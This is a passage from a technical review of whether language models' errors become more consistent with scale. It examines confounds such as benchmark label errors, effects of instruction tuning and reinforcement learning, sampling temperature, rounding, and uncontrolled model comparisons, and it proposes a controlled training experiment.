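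*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) found that the best-rated models were the least alike. Forty-seven people rated how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched expert reference answers. Claude and Gemini came closest to the references, but their scores on individual questions correlated at only 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 among the other eight models. This is weak evidence against the trend for more accurate models to make more similar errors, because an answer could differ from the reference and still be correct. The correlations also show only whether models departed from the references on the same questions, not whether they made the same mistakes.

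## What else changes with model size and can produce a trend

Few published comparisons change only a model's size. Larger models usually make fewer errors, and their developers may have trained them on different data or tuned them differently. Any of these differences can make errors look more or less consistent, even if parameter count and training compute have no effect of their own.

### Mistakes in the answer key

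Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 30 of them have a wrong answer marked as correct. Two models always answer those 30 correctly, so the benchmark scores those answers as wrong every time. On the other 970, one model has a true error rate of 20% and the other 2%.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 194 | 19.4 |
| Right answers scored as errors | 30 | 30 |
| Share of scored errors due to the key | 13% | 61% |
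| Chance that a scored error recurs, if half of true errors do | 57% | 80% |

The true errors are equally consistent in both models, but the scored errors look much more consistent in the stronger one. Resampling answers, retraining the model or rewording the question won't remove the false errors (correct answers scored as wrong), and an accurate model from another company will share them. These scoring mistakes therefore bias every test of consistency towards finding more consistent errors in better models.

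Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were flawed. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the 100 checked virology questions but 93% on those without flaws, so about 40 of its 43 answers marked wrong were on flawed questions.

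Not every flawed question produces a repeated error. If a question has two right answers, a model may alternate between them, and if the answer key is wrong, a model may match it. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones in law and formal logic, which they consider possible evidence of memorisation. In either case, flawed questions can have a large effect on a ranking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that a less powerful image classifier can overtake a more powerful one when label errors are common.

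Flawed questions and grading can account for most of the errors that recent models appear to make consistently. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine the 250 questions from four benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol missed on every attempt. Only 12 were real model errors. In 143 cases the question or reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader rejected a correct answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, an equal quantity.

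The experts also repaired 29 of the 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and dropped one. Each model tried each problem four times. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows what share of each model's errors came from problems it missed all four times.

| Model | Error rate, before → after correction | Share of errors on problems always missed, before → after |
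|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 39% → 13% | 72% → 16% |
| Fable 5 | 47% → 15% | 86% → 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% → 16% | 52% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% → 22% | 85% → 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 55% → 39% | 62% → 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73% → 45% | 77% → 58% |

Before the benchmark was corrected, Fable 5 seemed to have the most persistent failures. Afterwards Qwen3.8-27B did, and weaker models generally had more of them than stronger ones. The exact figures deserve little weight, since GPT-5.6-Sol's 16% is based on a single problem and some models had tools that others lacked. But the correction clearly changed which models seemed to repeat their errors most.

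Wrong answer keys can also produce agreement between models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found that 12 models all missed 107 of 3,076 medical questions, and that at least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of the 107, compared with 60 of the 445 questions where the four best models disagreed. If these classifications are correct, the 65 questions account for 6% of the errors scored against Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, and 18% of those scored against the strongest. No clinician checked the classifications, and an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the other models.

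Some model errors remain after benchmark labels are corrected. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised parts of 15 older benchmarks and attributed more than half of model failures on most of them to bad labels. But when asked which of two events happened second, several models still named the first more than 85% of the time.

### Training after pretraining

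Instruction tuning usually makes a model's answers less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in models developed from one 7-billion-parameter base, Olmo 3. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

The Think version, which learned from reasoning written by two other models, kept 38% of the base model's diversity. It lost nearly all of the rest when fine-tuned on that reasoning. The Instruct version kept 34%, but more of its loss came in a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, kept 93%. Turning off the Think model's written reasoning did not restore its diversity, so the loss was in the weights.

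The effect on errors is clearest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model was right 56% of the time, and a vote over 16 answers added 24 points, removing about 55% of its errors. The Think model was right 93% of the time, and a vote added 0.4 points, removing about 6% of its errors. Errors became rarer and much harder to remove by voting, although the parameter count did not change. Part of this change may come from mistakes in the answer key, since Vendrow and colleagues found errors in about 5% of GSM8K.

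Comparing base and tuned models at two sizes helps separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested Llama models on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. They usually sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together reach 90% probability. They also tried temperature 1 without the top-p limit.

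| Model | Accuracy, usual setting | Accuracy, temperature 1, no limit | Standard deviation between single samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 16.4 |

The two 70-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate at the usual setting, so accuracy doesn't explain why the tuned one varied so much less. The standard deviation is 20 points lower for the large tuned model than for the small base model, but the two base models differ by less than 9 points. These figures combine right and wrong answers.

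More direct evidence comes from changing the amount of tuning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version, then added fractions of the difference to the base model. The model's sampling behavior changed steadily as the fraction grew.

Reinforcement learning has more mixed effects. It barely reduced diversity in the Olmo 3 models that skipped the other stages, but in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) it made Qwen3.5-9B far more repetitive. On questions about what is in front of or behind what, two answers to an identical prompt matched 65% of the time before the experiment's training, about as often after fine-tuning on examples, and 89 to 94% of the time after reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning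 for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that as models' probabilities become more concentrated during this training, their responses vary less and their confidence matches their accuracy less well. Reinforcement learning may also make some errors permanent, since *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained this way could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before.

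The same training stages can affect models of different sizes differently. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured the effective number of choices OLMo-2 models had for each next token when writing stories. Fine-tuning on examples reduced this number by 42% in the 7-billion-parameter model but by only 15% in the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Temperature, rounding and hardware

Temperature can change which of two models repeats more errors, as it did for the small and large Llama models that answered each question ten times. Models run at the same temperature are not equally random, because the effect of temperature depends on how concentrated each model's probabilities already are. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models each simulated the same survey respondents ten times at temperature 0.2. On one question, agreement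 corrected for chance was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini. The models come from different companies, so the difference may be unrelated to size.

Published scores often come from different settings as well. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists evaluations of reasoning models at temperatures from 0 to 0.7. In the paper's own tests, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points.

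Rounding can make repeated answers differ even at temperature 0, as it did for the coding agents. When a machine rounds after each addition, the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, each sum rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of a group can change the order of additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

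Rounding has few chances to change a single-letter answer but thousands to change a long chain of reasoning. It therefore probably adds more variation to the outputs of models that write at length, and less to those of models with few near-ties between possible next tokens. There is little evidence on how this effect varies with model size.

Hardware may also contribute. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and accuracy on a mathematics competition differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, because their standard setup used random decoding and the competition had only 30 questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that providers of commercial services update their models without notice, so samples drawn weeks apart may come from different models.

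### Families that are not controlled experiments

Comparing models from the same developer removes some differences but often leaves others. Nananukul and Kejriwal say their pairs hold training recipe and data roughly constant. However, one pair is Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, and Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025. Another compares GPT-OSS 20B with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is 11 months newer and whose size is unpublished.

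Size is ambiguous for models that use only part of their weights for each token, because their training compute depends mainly on that part. GPT-OSS 120B has 5.6 times as many parameters as GPT-OSS 20B but uses only 1.4 times as many per token. Qwen 3.5 35B has almost four times as many parameters as Qwen 3.5 9B but uses a third as many per token. If the two Qwen models were trained on the same amount of text, the 35B model would have had less training compute.

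Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's output, can also obscure the effect of size. A student that imitates one teacher may inherit its consistent answers, including its errors. Small distilled models would then look more consistent than expected for their size, and their errors would resemble those of larger models. The heavy loss of diversity in Olmo 3 Think fits this account. Distillation might also help explain why matching wrong answers did not increase with size in Qwen3, as they did in Olmo and Gemma, but nobody has tested that.

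Even distilled models in the same series can differ in more than size. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill started from Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions started from the general Qwen2.5. A difference in error consistency between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions could therefore come from the earlier training rather than size.

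Statistical adjustment is a partial remedy. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *ConTestS*, tested whether a model assigns the same probability to a pair of adjacent words when it fills them in either order. They then estimated the effects of parameter count and training data separately:

variance of the mismatch = β₀ + β₁S + β₂V + β₃T + β₄ST

Here S is the parameter count, V is the amount of training data, and T is 1 for models that continue text and 0 for models like BERT. Mismatches grew with parameter count in the text-continuing models and shrank in the BERT-like ones. But each model supplies only one observation, and if the larger models nearly always have more data, the regression can hardly separate the effect of parameter count from that of data. The test also concerns probabilities rather than wrong answers.

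### Small tests and unsuitable questions

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models with 20 sampling seeds each. On competitions with 30 and 40 questions, scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. They call these figures standard deviations, but the score on 30 independently answered questions cannot have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. Averages over ten or more runs were much more stable.

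Measures of error consistency are noisier than accuracy because they use only the wrong answers. On a 400-question test, a model with 50% accuracy makes 200 errors and a model with 95% accuracy makes 20. If wrong answers recur 60% of the time, the standard error of that rate is about 3.5 points for the first model and 11 for the second. Distinguishing a recurrence rate of 55% from one of 65% would take about 370 errors from each model, or 7,400 questions for the more accurate one. Drawing more samples per question has limited benefit because a few unusual questions can still dominate the result. Hägele and colleagues caution that their estimates of bias and variance became stable for whole benchmarks but not necessarily for single questions.

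A question's difficulty also has to suit both models. If neither knows the answer, a model that guesses evenly among four options repeats a wrong answer 25% of the time, while one that always chooses option A repeats it every time. When accuracy is nearly perfect, the few remaining errors may mostly be mistakes in the answer key. Of the 3,076 medical questions, all 12 models got the same 1,448 right and the same 107 wrong, so only about half the questions can help tell the models apart.

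### Varying size and compute separately

A controlled experiment could build on the method of Ajroldi and colleagues by adding repeated seeds. They kept the learning rate constant for most of each run and lowered it over the last 20%. A researcher can copy such a run at several points and lower the learning rate in each copy, which gives a properly finished model for each amount of text.

A new experiment could use four sizes and four amounts of text, with ten seeds per size. The seed would change the starting weights and document order, but not the documents themselves. All models would share a design and use every parameter for every token, and none would learn from another model's output. The researchers would tune the learning rate for each size beforehand. The table gives each model's training compute in units of 10²⁰ operations.

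| Parameters | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion | 200 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | **7.2** |
| 0.6 billion | 1.8 | 3.6 | **7.2** | 14.4 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.6 | **7.2** | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| 2.4 billion | **7.2** | 14.4 | 28.8 | 57.6 |

Each row shows the effect of more compute at a fixed size. Each column shows the effect of size with the same text, though the larger models also use more compute. The four models in bold used equal compute but differ in size, so the larger ones saw less text.

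The whole grid would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1.4 times as many as Madaan and colleagues used to train their ten 7-billion-parameter models.

Each model would answer about 10,000 questions that even the smallest model can answer better than chance, half of them multiple-choice and half open-ended. Experts would check every question that all the models missed and a random sample of the rest, because checking only the failures would overlook wrong answer keys that models happen to match. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers could read the probability of each option directly, with the options in several orders. For open-ended questions, they would draw 30 answers at temperature 0.5 and another 30 at temperature 1, all on the same hardware and software, and repeat the temperature-0 answer to measure the effect of rounding. They would also reword each question twice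 to test sensitivity to the prompt.

The researchers would mainly measure how likely a wrong answer is to recur, separately for a new sample, a new seed and a new wording. They would use a model from outside the grid to sort the questions by difficulty. They would also compare small models trained on more text with larger models trained on less that reached the same accuracy. If their errors recurred equally often, size would seem to affect how often errors recur only through its effect on accuracy.

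Instruction tuning would come last, as a separate stage. The researchers could tune three seeds of each of the four equal-compute models three times each on the same data, producing 36 tuned models. The repeats matter even if accuracy hardly changes between them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that repeated reinforcement learning runs reached similar accuracy but produced models that differed widely in how often they admitted that a solution had failed.
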